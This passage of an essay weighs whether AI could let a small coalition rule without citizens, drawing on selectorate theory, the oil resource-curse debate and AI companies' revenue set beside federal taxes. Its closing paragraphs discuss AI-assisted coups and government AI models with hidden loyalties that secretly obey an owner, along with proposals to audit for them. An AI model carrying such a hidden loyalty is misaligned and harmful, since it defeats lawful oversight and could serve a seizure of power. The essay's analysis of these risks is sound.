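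But a ruler who needs 1,000 supporters might still build the schools, even though they no longer bring in any tax. If the schools are worth 3 to each person, his supporters prefer them to a payment of 1. In this example, elections protect people whose work has lost its value, as long as votes still decide who governs. Drago and Laine also expect that escaping the curse will require democracy.

The theory simplifies real politics, and the evidence for it is disputed. In 2008, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised how its statistical tests separated coalition size from other features of democracy. The theory's creators accepted this criticism but maintained that larger coalitions lead to more public goods. The theory also treats the size of the winning coalition as set by a country's institutions, so it cannot be used to predict whether AI would change those institutions.

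### What oil did to governments

Some oil-producing governments already earn money without needing much work from most of their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross suggested three reasons. Oil money let governments keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demanded less say. It also paid for larger security forces. Finally, fewer people moved into the industrial and service jobs that seem to encourage demands for democracy.

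Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. A weak state may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else, and it may be a dictatorship for the same reason. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises, or at least fall behind similar countries. They found no such general effect, and some results suggested that oil helped democracy.

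Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this analysis assumed oil had the same effect for two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then many governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. When they let the effect differ before and after this change, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980.

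This reply is persuasive because income should help a ruler only if he receives it. A test on new data would be more conclusive, since Andersen and Ross already knew the earlier study's findings when they divided the period. Much as oil profits once went to foreign companies, most of the money that companies earn from AI goes to their suppliers, staff and investors. The American government would become less dependent on its citizens only if it collected much more of that money.

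The evidence comes mostly from countries that were not democracies when their oil income grew. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. The precedent is therefore more worrying for an existing dictatorship than for the United States.

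Dictators with similar oil income can treat people very differently. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share their oil income when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that threat. The *AI-tocracy* study found that facial recognition already seems to help Chinese police limit unrest.

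Compared with oil, AI could make it either easier or harder for a small coalition to rule. An oil state still needs some people to run its wells and ministries, work that AI might eventually do. It also has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, whereas AI will not run out. But an AI company is more exposed to competition than the owner of an oilfield, because a rival can invent a cheaper or more capable model and take its customers. It may therefore be hard for any one company to collect a large, steady income.

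### The firms' revenue beside the government's

Comparing AI companies' revenue with the government's gives a rough test of how far this process has gone. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, had reported in August that Anthropic's rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

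| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 70 | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's revenue | 65 | 1.3% |
| Both together | 135 | 2.6% |
| Tax if all of it were profit | 28 | 0.5% |

The last row applies the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent. It greatly overstates what the two companies could pay, because they spend so much on computing. Taxes on personal income and wages supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government still depends mainly on people who work.

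Hadshar's article includes an invented scenario in which AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032. At the present tax rate and level of federal revenue, they would need taxable profits of more than $12 trillion a year, equal to about two-fifths of US GDP. A higher tax rate would lower that figure, but the companies would still have to become far larger than any in history.

Rapid growth makes the scenario hard to dismiss completely. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled in less than a year, from just over $20 billion in 2025. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass $12 trillion in a little over four years. No company of their size has grown that fast for so long, and revenue is not profit. Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow their growth.

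Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If the corporate share rose towards those levels, they would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" was taking hold. A falling share from taxes on work might be a better sign, since ordinary companies could also earn more by using AI to replace their staff. Revenue would still be a poor guide to the risk of a coup, which depends on who controls the government's weapons and computer systems.

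### Would people have time to respond?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between what a model can do and how widely people use it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share.

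Slow adoption would give voters and courts time to respond. This weakens Drago and Laine's argument, which requires AI to replace most workers, more than it weakens the argument about coups. An army could automate its command systems while most hospitals and law firms still worked much as before. Slow change is also compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that many small losses of influence add up. More time helps only if people notice those losses and can still reverse them.

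### Who would resist?

Many people would have reason to resist a narrower coalition, including some members of the current one. Suppose a ruler who needs 1,000 supporters wants to rely on only ten. Each supporter now gains 3 from clean water. After the change, ten of them would receive 100 each and the rest nothing, so a supporter with an equal chance of being chosen would gain only 1 on average. Supporters should therefore oppose the change unless they already know they will be among the ten. This means a plotter benefits from secrecy and from AI systems that let him act without asking the thousand.

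Voters also have reason to resist, and many Americans had turned against the AI industry by the 2026 elections. British rulers made concessions to an excluded group in 1832, after the Swing riots. But a government has less to fear from riots if it can stop them without asking soldiers to fire on their neighbours. Hadshar also fears that people might not understand what is happening in time to organise, because events move too fast or powerful people deliberately mislead them.

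The people at the top may not cooperate with one another. Anthropic is already at odds with both OpenAI and the Defense Department. Such divisions make it harder for one small group to control everything, but they don't automatically protect the public. Rival elites may look for allies among ordinary people, but they have less reason to if those people have neither useful work nor votes that count. Competition can also make each side automate faster for fear of falling behind.

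The owners of AI companies have another reason to be careful, because they keep their wealth only as long as courts and police enforce their property rights. Gusinsky lost NTV to a government that could put him in prison. If the American president no longer needed voters, judges or human soldiers, he might not need AI owners for long either, since he could take their data centres and keep their engineers. Owners who expect this should want to keep independent courts, even if they dislike paying taxes to support the rest of the population.

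This protection would weaken if the police and the army ran on the companies' AI systems. An owner whose models secretly obeyed him would no longer have to trust the state to protect his property, and the state could not safely threaten him. Hadshar therefore recommends checking government models for hidden loyalties and training them to follow the law, whoever gives the orders. Outside inspectors could make such loyalties harder to hide if neither the companies nor the president could choose the inspectors alone.
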